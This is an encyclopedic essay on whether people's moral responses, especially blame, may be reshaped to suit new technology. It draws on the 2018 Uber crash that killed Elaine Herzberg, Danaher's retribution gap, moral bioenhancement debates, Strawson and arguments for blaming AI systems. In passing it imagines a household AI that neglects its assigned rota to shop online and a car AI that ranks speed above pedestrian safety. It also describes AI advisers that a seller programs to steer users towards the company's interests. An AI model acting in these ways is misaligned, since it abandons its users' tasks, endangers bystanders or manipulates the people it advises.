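# Is it legitimate to reshape human moral responses so that they fit new technology?

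## What it means to fit moral responses to a technology

Moral responses are the judgements, emotions and practices with which people react to conduct or harm, such as blame, guilt, outrage and forgiveness. A new technology often provokes such responses, and when the two clash, people can redesign the technology, rewrite the rules around it, or try to change the responses. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists disagree about when it is legitimate to try to change the responses. Much of their argument concerns blame for harm that autonomous machines cause. Blaming someone means holding them at fault for a wrong, usually with anger and a demand for an answer, an apology or punishment.

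### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat as a backup.

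The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency to reduce the force of a crash, and relied on Vasquez to step in. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and too few safeguards against their complacency, and it listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and the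 state's weak supervision of testing as further factors.

Only one of these parties faced criminal charges. WAMC (2019) reported that a prosecutor from another county, who took the case because the local office had a potential conflict of interest, found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The prosecutor gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee in the car. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anybody in her position to respond instantly.

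Other people in Arizona attacked driverless vehicles that had no part in the crash. Waymo, a driverless-car company that grew out of Google, had been testing vans in the nearby city of Chandler since 2017. In January 2019 the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* carried a report of at least 21 attacks on them over two years. People threw rocks, slashed a tyre and tried to run vans off the road. One man waved a revolver at a van and its backup driver, told police that he despised driverless cars, and mentioned Herzberg's death.

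There is little evidence that the whole series of attacks was revenge for Herzberg's death. Only the man with the revolver is on record as mentioning her, and the count covers two years, so it may include attacks from before she died. One couple said their trouble with the vans began when one nearly hit their ten-year-old son. Another man was drunk and sick of seeing the vans in his neighbourhood. Motives are no clearer now. Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, from November 2026, described a man in Denver who was immobilising Waymo cars and throwing eggs at them, for reasons nobody had established.

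### Danaher's argument for a retribution gap

Two years before the crash, the legal philosopher John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that autonomous machines would leave people wanting to punish somebody but unable to find anybody who deserved it. Earlier writers had described responsibility gaps, where a machine causes harm and nobody seems to meet the conditions for being responsible. Andreas Matthias raised the problem for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow raised it for autonomous weapons.

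When a machine harms someone, there may be no one to compensate the victim or no culprit to punish, and Danaher treats these as separate problems. Lawmakers can address the first with strict liability, which makes a firm pay without proof that it could have foreseen the harm, or with a social insurance fund, which can pay when no one is at fault. Compensation does not solve the second problem, which Danaher calls the "retribution gap", a mismatch between people's wish to punish someone for the harm and the lack of anyone who deserves punishment.

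Danaher's argument starts from the psychological claim that when an agent causes a moral harm, people look to blame that agent, or somebody answerable for it, and want punishment in proportion to fault. As evidence, Danaher points out that people readily see agency behind events, even where there is none. All human societies punish, and in experiments people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. People also tend to punish according to what they think the offender deserves, even if they say they favour deterrence. Danaher adds that many moral and legal philosophers think this retributive attitude is correct.

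The second premise is that robots will cause more harm as they take on more work. Danaher argues that even if robots are safer than the people they replace, a small risk per task adds up as the tasks multiply, and nobody knows how to build a morally perfect machine. It follows from the two premises that people will increasingly want to blame robots, or the manufacturers and programmers behind them.

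The argument then depends mostly on the claim that neither the robots nor their makers will usually deserve retributive blame. On Danaher's account, such blame requires that the culprit intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent about it; ordinary carelessness is not enough. Danaher doubts that software has the relevant kind of beliefs and intentions, or any sensitivity to moral reasons. Experience with companies, which are also unusual agents, suggests that punishing robots alone would not satisfy people anyway. After the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers punished as well as banks fined.

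A machine that learns can behave in ways that its programmers neither intended nor recklessly ignored. Any remaining fault is spread over a large team, so each member's share is small compared with the gravity of a death. Danaher considers widening recklessness to cover anyone who builds an autonomous machine, but rejects the idea as unfair to people who could not have foreseen what happened. Danaher accepts that blaming a maker will sometimes be right, and claims only that it gets harder as machines become more autonomous.

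If people are looking for a culprit and nobody qualifies, there is a retribution gap, and more robots will mean more such cases. A strict retributivist can reply that nothing is missing, because no guilty person has escaped punishment. Danaher accepts this account of what retributivism requires, but thinks the danger is that frustrated people may blame a scapegoat, or lose trust in a legal system that punishes no one and take justice into their own hands. Danaher also sees an opening for reformers who want to abandon retribution, since repeated harms without culprits would unsettle existing habits of punishment.

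The Herzberg case supports only part of this. The NTSB found fault with both the driver and people at the company, so the case was never a pure retribution gap. It looks more like several parties shared the fault and only one was punished. Danaher's argument applies more strongly to a car with nobody in the driver's seat, because there would be no driver to prosecute, as there was in Arizona.

### Less blame, moved blame and blame for the machine

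One way to close the gap by changing the response is to blame less. People would come to treat some deaths caused by machines as they treat deaths from natural causes, with grief and a demand for repairs but no search for a culprit. Danaher mentions in passing that retributivists could tell ordinary people to "recalibrate" their judgements in this way.

People can also shift blame to another human being. Danaher discusses a proposal to treat the senior managers of a robotics company like military commanders, who answer for what their troops do. If the rule were public in advance, managers would take on the risk knowingly and would have reason to be careful. But such rules can punish people for what they could not control. Danaher's example is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed after the Second World War for crimes by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although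 communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. A company may also shift blame down to the employee nearest the machine, which is roughly what Vasquez's lawyer complained of.

People can instead extend blame to the machine itself. They already do this to some extent, and experiments suggest they do it more readily when a robot looks human or explains little of what it is doing. A manufacturer could exploit this by building robots that are more humanlike and less transparent. Danaher objects that people would be tricking themselves into believing they had found a culprit. The manufacturer would also benefit, because people who direct their anger at the robot may never direct it at the firm.

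"Fit" can mean that a moral response no longer causes trouble for a technology, or that it matches the facts because the person blamed deserves the blame. Giving up blame for a crash that no one could have foreseen or prevented would fit in both senses. If Arizonans had stopped being angry about Herzberg's death, testing would have gone more smoothly, but they would have overlooked the failures that the NTSB found at Uber.

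### Changes nobody planned

Technologies also change moral beliefs and practices without anyone intending it. The term "techno-moral change" covers both intended and unintended changes of this kind. *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?* (Hillenbrink and Löhr, 2026) gives the examples of the mechanical ventilator, autonomous weapons and gene editing, which have challenged the concepts of death, responsibility and health respectively.

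Danaher and the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra sorted the ways in which this happens into six mechanisms in 2023. Two are decisional, meaning that they alter the choices people face:

- Technology adds options, and occasionally removes them. The ventilator made it possible to keep a body alive after the brain had ceased to function, and so to preserve organs for donation. Ethicists had to decide whether that was permissible, and most concluded that it was.
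- It changes what a choice costs. Reliable contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from about 85 per cent to under 5, on some estimates, and sex before marriage lost much of its stigma.

Three are relational:

- Technology makes new relationships possible. Companion robots raise the question of whether people owe anything to a machine.
- It changes what people expect of each other within a relationship. Email and smartphones created a duty to reply promptly, which some countries have since limited by law.
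- It shifts the balance of power. Once American car buyers could compare prices online and hang up on a salesman, dealers bargained more honestly.

The last is perceptual. Technology supplies new information, images and metaphors, and people judge what they see through them. Obstetric ultrasound presented the foetus as a separate being and a possible patient. Its moral effect depended on what viewers already believed. It strengthened the case for protecting the foetus for some viewers and allowed others to consider ending a pregnancy after a diagnosis.

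A reply, *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, adds that moral concepts mediate a technology's effects. The ventilator changed what doctors could do, but the concept of brain death gave its moral implications a definite form.

These mechanisms could change how people assign blame. A driverless car, for example, changes whom a pedestrian expects to answer for a crash, even if its manufacturer never considered blame. Danaher and Sætra describe social morality, the beliefs and habits that people actually have, and leave open whether the moral truth ever changes. Their taxonomy can therefore explain a shift in blame without settling whether it was an improvement.

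### Changes somebody makes

Anyone who wants to change moral responses on purpose can use the same mechanisms. People can work on themselves, by reasoning about whether their anger is deserved or by practising a different reaction until it becomes a habit. A state can argue its case in public, or change the criminal law and let habits of blame follow. A deployer (the company, agency or person that puts a technology into use among other people) can choose the words that frame a crash, such as "operator error" or "system failure", and can design a machine's face, voice and explanations. An AI system that people consult about a crash can supply the argument or the framing. There are also biomedical means, such as a drug that dampens anger, which a person might choose or a state might impose.

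There is no sharp line between deliberate and unintended change. A company may discover after launch that its robot's friendly appearance draws anger away from the company. If it keeps the design for that reason, it has begun to change people's responses on purpose, even though the robot is the same.

When somebody sets out to change people's moral responses, the change is legitimate if they have the right to make it in the way they do. This is separate from whether the result is good. Imagine that a company secretly tunes its delivery robots to look contrite after a collision. Pedestrians forgive the robots, attacks on staff stop, and a technology that saves lives spreads faster. Even if these results are good, people could object that the company had no right to manage their anger in secret. A legitimate process could also lead to an unjust result, for example if a town decided after a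 fair and open debate that backup drivers should take all the blame for crashes.

The couple in Chandler had both kinds of complaint. They feared for their son, which is a complaint about results. The wife also objected that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part in Waymo's "beta test". Waymo's spokeswoman responded to the attacks by talking about safety and about how welcoming Arizonans had been, the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* reported. A perfect safety record would resolve only the first complaint.

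People disagree about how separate the two questions are. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone, will say that the right to bring a change about depends only on whether the results are good enough, and that secrecy is wrong only because of the harm it does. Someone who thinks that people have a claim over their own moral judgement will ask whether they had reasons to weigh and a chance to refuse, however good the results.

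## The case for changing people's responses

The case for changing people's moral responses starts from the harm those responses can do. Someone who swears at a delivery robot does little damage, but a driver who tries to run a van off the road may kill the person inside. If a reaction is both mistaken and dangerous, it seems sensible to try to change it.

### Minds that took shape before robots

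The philosopher Sven Nyholm states this idea in its most general form in *Humans and Robots* (2020). Human minds, and the ethical and legal ideas people live by, developed before robots and AI existed. Nyholm claims that they are poorly, or at least not ideally, suited to dealing with these machines, and that this mismatch can harm people or put them at risk. He concludes that people must, for their own sake, either adapt the machines to human nature or try to adapt human minds to the machines.

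Nyholm traces the trouble to four habits of mind, according to Durt's (2022) review of his book *Humans and Robots*. People attribute beliefs and wishes to animals and things as well as to each other. Their quick intuitions can conflict with their slower reasoning, so a robot may seem like a person to someone who knows it is not one. They sort the world into insiders and outsiders. They save effort wherever they can, which makes them behave very differently from robots.

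Legal ideas fit robots no better, because law usually expects an agent to act freely and spontaneously, and robots do not seem able to. Morales (2023) argues in *A Review of Humans and Robots* that people therefore either credit a robot with intentions it does not have or, when discussing who is responsible, wrongly assume that it plays no active part.

Durt points out that the argument does not need its first premise. If the fit is poor and can hurt people, and people should protect themselves from harm, the conclusion follows no matter when their minds took shape. An emotion's age alone is therefore no reason to change it. Fear of fire is older than any robot and still serves people well. Anyone who wants to change a response has to show what harm it does now.

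Durt accepts the conclusion as a very general claim, but adds that the details matter once someone asks how people should adapt. Adapting might only mean learning what a particular robot can and cannot do. A pedestrian who learns that a driverless car does not understand a wave of the hand gains a factual belief without changing their values. According to another review of the book, *Sven Nyholm* (Sand, 2020), Nyholm also defends compulsory speed regulation in ordinary cars, to make roads safer where people and driverless cars mix. That measure would change how people drive but not their feelings. Changing whom they blame for a crash is a much deeper adaptation, and the general argument gives it no special support.

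The "either/or" also leaves open which side should adapt, who may decide, and whether both could adapt. Changing the rules is another option, since a new liability law could reduce the harm without altering anyone's mind or any machine. But Nyholm's argument does require the adaptation to be for people's own sake. Teaching pedestrians to be calm about a car that is too dangerous for the road fails that requirement. Utrecht University's *Can humans be friends with a robot?* reports that Nyholm gives the public similar advice, which is to be open to new ways of interacting with robots but stay critical of the dangers.

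### Weapons that outgrew moral psychology

Nyholm stresses an affinity with the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who think that the poor fit could end civilisation. In *The Art of Misunderstanding Moral Bioenhancement* (2014), they describe a "dangerous mismatch" between the power of modern technology and moral capacities that evolved for life in small, close-knit societies. They propose deliberately improving people's moral motives or judgement through education and, if possible, through drugs or genetic changes. They call this moral enhancement, and the biological kind moral bioenhancement.

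Persson and Savulescu base their argument on the claim that it is easier to do great harm than equally great good. They write in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013) that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. The World Health Organization needed ten years and the cooperation of every country to eradicate smallpox. Persson and Savulescu think that people who released a modified strain at the world's major airports could kill as many as the vaccine saved, in much less time. They compare a life to a house of cards, which stands only while all or most of the cards stay in place, so that removing one is enough to bring it down.

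The extreme case is what Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. No one can do an equal amount of good, because no one can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever. In the middle of the twentieth century, only a few states acquired the power to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will acquire it this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. Even if only a tiny proportion of those people were malicious, that would be enough to cause Ultimate Harm.

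They doubt that education alone can remove the danger, because people often know what is right and fail to do it. In their view, moral progress since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates has been small compared with technical progress, despite all the moral teaching since then. They take altruism and a sense of justice to be the core moral dispositions. They cite the similarity of identical twins and the greater empathy they find in women as evidence that these dispositions have a biological basis. If they are right, biology might offer a way to strengthen both. They admit that the techniques for doing so are not imminent and may arrive too late.

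Persson and Savulescu hope for people who are fit to live with dangerous technology because they will not misuse it. Such people need not be any readier to accept a company's product. Persson and Savulescu even allow for anger, which they think may be necessary to make offenders change their ways. The anger should be proportionate to the offence, and a sense of justice should stop people from directing it at those who do not deserve it. An Arizonan who met this description would have left the Waymo vans alone and might well have stayed angry with Uber.

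Critics dispute both the supposed cause of the problem and the proposed solution. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that war, terrorism and climate change result mostly from political and economic inequality, and that some societies have kept such threats in check for long periods without altering anyone's biology. Sparrow also asks why anyone should trust people who cannot handle existing technology to run a programme of moral enhancement. An authoritarian government could use the same techniques to make its citizens docile, which is probably easier than making them good. *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014), a post on the blog of Savulescu's own research centre, the Oxford Uehiro Centre, similarly argues that if people are as bad as supporters of enhancement assume, it is hard to see who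 could start the project.

Persson and Savulescu can reply that the danger is urgent enough to justify looking for any remedy that might help. That is a good reason to do research, but a weaker reason to let a government use whatever the research finds.

### Harris and the freedom to do wrong

The philosopher John Harris has been one of the most persistent critics of moral enhancement, although he favours most other kinds of human enhancement. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he argued that the only reliable ways to make people more moral are traditional methods such as education and parental supervision, and general improvements in thinking ability. His best-known objection is that the gap between knowing the good and doing it is "a region entirely inhabited by freedom", so a treatment that closed the gap would take away what he calls, echoing Milton, the freedom to fall.

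It is not obvious why this freedom is worth having, and *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that Harris gives more than one answer. In some places he says that autonomy requires it, and in others that virtue does, since nobody deserves credit for goodness they could not have avoided. The objection also covers both treatments that only stop people from acting on bad motives and treatments that change the motives themselves.

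Persson and Savulescu reply that moral bioenhancement does not curtail freedom, whether or not free choices can be determined by earlier causes. If they can be, a treatment that more often makes people do what they think is good leaves them as free as a naturally virtuous person, whose character also determines their choices. If free choices must be undetermined, no treatment can fully control them.

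The second half of this reply is too quick, because a treatment could leave a person less free without controlling them completely. The first half works only if the treatment helps people act on their own judgement. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Thomas Douglas distinguishes a treatment that implants a powerful desire to give to charity from one that reduces the temptation to act against one's own sincere judgement. The first may restrict a person's true self, but the second is much harder to object to. A man who believes his anger at Waymo is unfair, but cannot shake it off, could take a calming drug without giving up any freedom he values. The same drug would override the judgement of a neighbour who shares the anger and thinks it is right.

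A drug meant to improve moral responses may also change them in the wrong cases. Sparrow notes that ecstasy encourages compassion, but can make people behave worse when morality requires them to follow a principle or to help someone far away. A drug that dampened anger would presumably dampen it towards the guilty too. Persson and Savulescu reply in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) that by more sympathy they mean more sympathy when there is reason for it, so a drug that clouded people's thinking would not count as an enhancement. This answers the objection by definition, but it doesn't show that anyone can make a drug that selective, and they do not claim that anyone has.

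### The God Machine

In a 2012 thought experiment, Savulescu and Persson imagined a computer, the God Machine, that monitors every human mind and can alter a thought within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit an act such as murder, torture or rape. The person then changes their mind or forgets the idea. The machine ignores petty theft and tax evasion, because its designers regard interference with freedom as bad in itself and allow it only to prevent something worse.

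Persson and Savulescu do not call the machine moral enhancement, since it blocks wicked decisions without improving anyone's motives. They use it to test how much the freedom to do wrong is worth. Someone who decides against murder on good grounds never activates the machine and reasons exactly as they would have without it, so Persson and Savulescu think that person still deserves credit for the decision. Someone who would have killed loses a freedom, but *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes the 2012 paper's argument that the absence of victims would outweigh this loss.

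In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) replies that people can lose a freedom even if they never try to use it. Some seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. If the machine secretly replaced the pills with sugar, Harris thinks it would wrong these people even if they all died naturally and never opened the bottle. Harris also doubts that a machine able to make fine moral distinctions would keep to its makers' programme. It might conclude that sight leads people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born blind.

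Sparrow objects that whoever controls the God Machine has a master's power over everyone. He draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine's list of forbidden acts. But some acts would stay on the list permanently, and the machine would alter the minds of any members who were about to vote to remove those acts.

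The example does show that freedom need not always come first, since few people would let a child die to preserve a murderer's freedom of choice. In an interview, *To Be Human is to Be Better* (Savulescu and Giannopoulou, 2025), Savulescu says this is the example's purpose and warns that real machines would make mistakes, as courts do. He would still want to explore one narrow version, an ankle bracelet that could detect when an adult was about to abuse a child and immobilise the adult until help came.

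These cases do little to support changing how people blame. The God Machine would prevent atrocities but leave lesser wrongs alone. Wanting to see somebody punished for a crash harms no one unless someone acts on it, and the police can already deal with people who throw rocks at driverless cars. If interfering with freedom is justified only when it prevents a greater harm, as Persson and Savulescu say, then the danger of nuclear war or engineered smallpox cannot justify treating people for resentment of driverless cars.

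### Retraining the wish to punish

The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld applies the case for change to blame. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2019), he accepts Danaher's account of how a retribution gap arises, but thinks the important question is what people should do with their wish to punish. He argues that they should stop trusting it and train themselves not to act on it.

The first step is a debunking argument, meant to show that an intuition is poor evidence because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. Kraaijeveld takes the argument from the philosopher Wiegman, who distinguishes mental processes that value an action for its expected results from those that value the action itself. Anger is of the second kind, because an angry person wants the offender to suffer whether or not any good will come of it. Retributivists hold that punishment does have some value apart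 from its results.

Wiegman then argues that anger evolved because of the results of punishing, such as deterring people from doing harm. If so, people would feel that punishment is valuable in itself even if its only value lay in its results. The feeling therefore doesn't show whether retributivists are right. They may still be right, but they need other evidence.

Kraaijeveld adds that retributive blame requires a culprit. When a machine causes harm and leaves a true retribution gap, there is no culprit, so the wish to punish "points to nothing". Acting on that wish is likely to hurt someone who does not deserve it. Kraaijeveld gives the attacks on Waymo's vans as an example but grants that the attackers' motives are uncertain.

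People cannot switch off an intuition at will, but they can shape it indirectly, much as some psychologists and philosophers recommend for unconscious racial bias. They can use an if-then plan, a sentence they rehearse until the response becomes automatic. Someone might practise: "If I learn of robot harm but cannot identify a target for blame, then I will think that retribution is not the appropriate response." Kraaijeveld regards this as practical and feasible. But the research Kraaijeveld cites in support is about tests of implicit attitudes, and a rehearsed sentence may have less effect on a bereaved parent than on a laboratory volunteer.

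If the debunking argument works, it applies to more than robots. Kraaijeveld accepts that it applies wherever people use retributive intuitions as evidence, so it also applies to the feeling that a murderer deserves to suffer. It does not show that punishing the murderer is wrong, because deterrence, public safety or a separate argument for retribution might justify the punishment.

This breadth creates a problem for the argument about machines. If there is really no culprit, a committed retributivist already agrees that nobody should be punished, so the debunking adds little. When someone is to blame, the argument removes one reason for punishing them but leaves others. Kraaijeveld's case therefore depends mostly on the absence of anyone to blame.

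The argument may also threaten a belief that Kraaijeveld relies on. Most people feel that punishing an innocent person is wrong even when it would have good results. That feeling may also have evolved for its useful effects, and if so, the same reasoning would stop it from counting as evidence. Kraaijeveld could still condemn scapegoating for the damage it does, but the objection to attacking a Waymo driver would then depend on the consequences rather than the driver's innocence.

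Wiegman's explanation also gives us a reason to keep some anger. If anger evolved because it deters people from doing harm, it may still be useful against anyone it can deter. A company that expects public fury after a preventable death has a reason to put a second employee in the car. The debunking argument also doesn't apply to much of blame, because people who blame somebody usually want an explanation and an apology, and they can want both without believing that suffering is valuable in itself.

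Kraaijeveld's conclusion does not apply when a company is culpable. Kraaijeveld assumes that nobody deserves blame, and acknowledges that there would be no retribution gap if someone always did. The Herzberg case, which opens the paper, fits this argument badly because people who wanted Uber to answer for what happened were responding to real failings.

The problem goes beyond one example because, under the if-then plan as worded, people let go of retribution when they cannot identify anyone to blame, which can happen even when somebody is at fault. After a crash, most of the evidence is in the company's software and internal records, which bystanders cannot access. Someone who has learned to follow the plan by habit might give up on blame before any investigation had begun, and a secretive company would benefit most. Kraaijeveld partly anticipates this in a footnote, where people first follow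 an earlier plan to try to find a culprit. A safer version would have them wait for an independent investigation before letting go of retribution.

Even if people have a duty to retrain themselves in the cases that remain, it does not follow that others may retrain them. Kraaijeveld describes a form of self-control in which a person reflects on their own reactions and decides to reshape them. Many duties leave that decision to the person who has them. People ought to be grateful to those who help them, for example, but a benefactor has no right to slip them a drug that makes them grateful. Others may stop someone from throwing a rock because it could injure somebody, but that right does not extend to changing the anger behind the throw.

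In a 2008 passage that Harris quotes, Persson and Savulescu wrote that the use of safe moral enhancements should be "obligatory", and immediately added that they would be "compulsory". But a person can have an obligation without others forcing them to meet it. Sparrow accepts that people may use drugs to change their own motives, but objects when some people use them to change others. People may still argue with someone whose anger they think is misplaced, as Kraaijeveld does by publishing the paper, and their listeners can decide for themselves whether to practise the plan.

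### AI advisers that start from a person's own values

People who want to change their own responses may find it hard to do alone, and several philosophers have proposed AI systems that could help. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2023) describe two main designs, both of which predate today's chatbots. Savulescu and Hannah Maslen suggested a system that would monitor a person's body, mental state and surroundings, warn them of likely biases, and recommend what to do based on what their stated values imply. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers preferred a system modelled on Socrates, which would ask questions and leave the person to reach a conclusion.

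The two designs would respond differently to an angry person, such as a woman who reads about a fatal crash and wants the backup driver jailed. She has told her adviser that she blames people only for what they could reasonably have prevented. The first design might warn her that she is tired and upset, and point out that by her own standard she should look at the company's decisions as well as the driver's. The Socratic design might ask what she would have done in the driver's seat, and whether her standard is the right one. Either could leave her less angry with the driver and angrier with the company. Neither design favours calm over anger, unlike a programme to make people accept a technology.

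An adviser that takes a person's stated values as given can make them more consistent without making them better. It could, for example, help a bigot apply his prejudices more consistently. A Socratic adviser can question the values themselves, but whoever chooses the questions has considerable influence over the conclusion. Researchers are now studying language models as moral advisers. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) evaluates them as moral assistants, and *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026), whose title recalls Socrates' description of himself as a midwife to other people's ideas, deals with the personas they should adopt.

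Another problem is that a person who simply accepts an adviser's verdict on each crash may blame more fairly without getting better at judging whom to blame. Erler and Müller compare such an adviser to a calculator, which gives the right answer without improving anyone's arithmetic. In the 2025 interview, Savulescu argues that AI should enhance people's moral deliberation and never replace it, and he calls a machine that decides what is best for someone "deeply dehumanizing".

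Erler and Müller also warn that the company selling an adviser might program it to steer users towards conclusions that suit the company or its business partners. They suggest requiring certification, which some financial advisers already need, and requiring the system to always give detailed reasons for its advice. A user advised to forgive a carmaker could then check whether the reasons came from the user's own values.

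## The case for keeping the responses and changing the machines

Drugs, rehearsed sentences and AI advisers all act on the angry person. Nyholm's argument also allowed for adapting machines to human nature, and some philosophers and social scientists think most of the adapting should be done to the machines. In their view, people achieve something by blaming, and deployers should build and run their machines so that people can still achieve it.

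Fairness gives some support to changing the machines rather than people's responses. A company chooses to put a driverless car on the road and hopes to profit from it, but pedestrians don't choose to encounter it. Changing one product may also be easier than changing everyone who comes across it. But if people's anger rests on a mistake, redesigning a car to accommodate it could waste money or delay a safer vehicle. Defenders of this view therefore need to explain what people would lose by blaming less.

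### What people do by blaming

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) describe several good effects of blame, which they call its functions. They count many reactions as blame, from open anger to calmly unfriending someone online.

Suppose a woman tells a cruel joke about a friend, and the friend objects. The objection starts a conversation in which the woman can learn how the joke came across, explain herself and ask for forgiveness. It may stop her doing it again. It's also a protest that nobody should treat the friend like that. If a colleague objects on the friend's behalf, he shows the friend that she has support and shows everyone else which standards he holds. If the woman keeps telling such jokes, the friend can trust her less and see less of her.

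None of this requires believing that wrongdoers ought to suffer. Altehenger and Menges reject that belief and doubt that retribution is a valuable function of blame, so Kraaijeveld's debunking argument does not affect their defence.

Institutions can serve some of the purposes of these moral responses. The NTSB would have investigated Herzberg's death no matter how calmly the public reacted, and accident investigators can find a cause without blaming anyone. An official report seems less able to replace a protest by the victim's family or a neighbour's show of support for them.

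### Strawson on resentment

If blame is defended by its effects, critics can reply that something else might have the same effects with fewer drawbacks. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, offers a deeper defence. He asked whether blame would still make sense if determinism were true, or roughly, if earlier causes fixed everything people do. He began with how people ordinarily treat each other. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but I won't resent the accident in the way I would resent the contempt.

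Strawson uses the term "reactive attitudes" for responses such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which people have to the goodwill, ill will or indifference they show each other. Indignation is the same kind of response on someone else's behalf, and guilt is the kind people direct at themselves. He thinks these attitudes are connected, and that someone who resented every injury to himself and none to anybody else would be a sort of moral solipsist, if such a person is even possible.

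People drop their resentment for two different reasons. They may accept an excuse, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", and still treat the person as a responsible adult who wasn't at fault this time. Or they may decide that the person is a small child, or severely deluded, and take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, seeing them as someone to manage, treat or train. They can still fight with or talk to such a person, but they can't quarrel or reason with them.

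Anyone can adopt the objective attitude towards an ordinary adult for a while, as a matter of policy or to rest from the strains of involvement. Strawson thinks nobody could keep it up towards everyone, because people are not capable of the "human isolation" it would bring. If they could choose whether to do so, he adds, they would have to weigh what human life would gain and lose, and the truth of determinism would not settle the matter.

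Strawson defends the framework of reactive attitudes as a whole, which gives less protection to any particular habit of blame. He says that inside the framework there is "endless room for modification, redirection, criticism, and justification". It already allows people to excuse an engineer who could not have foreseen a crash, so they could follow Danaher's suggestion and recalibrate their judgements about such crashes without becoming isolated from each other. Strawson's argument counts against a much larger project, in which a society stops holding people to account and only manages them.

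It also bears on how companies treat angry members of the public. A firm takes the objective attitude towards pedestrians when it regards their resentment as an obstacle to sales and looks for a friendlier headlamp design to reduce it, though it could answer their complaint instead. Strawson made a similar point about proposals to treat all offenders this way, which he thought one could really address only to "the powerful, the authorities".

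Altehenger and Menges are sceptical of the claim, made by some philosophers, that close relationships depend on resentment, and they leave it out of their argument. McGeer (2014) brings the two defences closer together by reading Strawson as an avowed consequentialist. Yet Strawson also wrote that an account of blame based only on its social usefulness leaves out something vital. The disagreement affects whether people should ever give up blame. If blame matters only for its effects, they should give it up as soon as they find a better tool, but there may be no such tool if resenting someone is part of regarding them as a person.

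### Extending blame to machines

Altehenger and Menges conclude that people have a reason to blame AI systems as well as each other. They limit the claim to systems that are agents in the philosopher Christian List's minimal sense, meaning that the systems represent how things are, have goals, and act on both. They think many existing systems qualify.

The main example is a driverless car that prioritises getting its customers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. People who blame the car can protest against its priorities, discuss with each other why those priorities are wrong, and show that they care about pedestrians. The car need not understand any of this. People already condemn long-dead slaveholders and Nazis, who cannot explain themselves or apologise, and talking about them in this way helps the living think about right and wrong.

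Blame can also mark a change in a relationship. Altehenger and Menges borrow this account from the philosopher Tim Scanlon, who gives the example of a ferry company that loses its licence after a fatal accident because the public no longer trusts it. Altehenger and Menges imagine a household whose AI system draws up the staff rota. When the system starts neglecting the rota to search for bargains online, the household stops relying on it and orders a new one.

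Blame might even improve a machine's behaviour. A supervisor could review the complaints and reprogram it, or it could learn from a large collection of examples. Such a machine would have no weakness of will and would not respond to criticism by blaming somebody else. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots should have a similar capacity, which it calls "machine guilt". This is a painless internal state that registers a wrong and its seriousness, and prompts the robot to revise its model of what it is permitted to do. The essay concedes that such robots are a long way off.

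Some of these examples are stronger than others. Replacing an unreliable rota system looks much like returning a faulty kettle, and few people would call that blame. The comparison with the dead works better for protest, but a slaveholder chose to own slaves, whereas somebody else set the car's priorities or trained it in a way that produced them. A conversation about why the car puts speed before safety will therefore soon become one about the company.

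Altehenger and Menges claim only that there is a "pro tanto" reason to blame machines, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. They separate whether blaming a machine makes sense from whether the machine is blameworthy, and leave the second question open. Blaming those who don't deserve it is normally unjust because blame hurts. But current machines feel nothing and probably have no wish to avoid criticism, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to them.

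### Who gets out of the way

Blaming a machine may still wrong someone if it lets the person responsible escape. *Who is responsible?* (2025) discusses the philosopher Dina Babushkina's argument that a blamed robot is an empty placeholder for the responsible person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies might evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". One researcher interviewed for *No One to Blame* (2026) similarly complained that the science-fiction idea of a conscious, autonomous system "detracts from the real-life harm".

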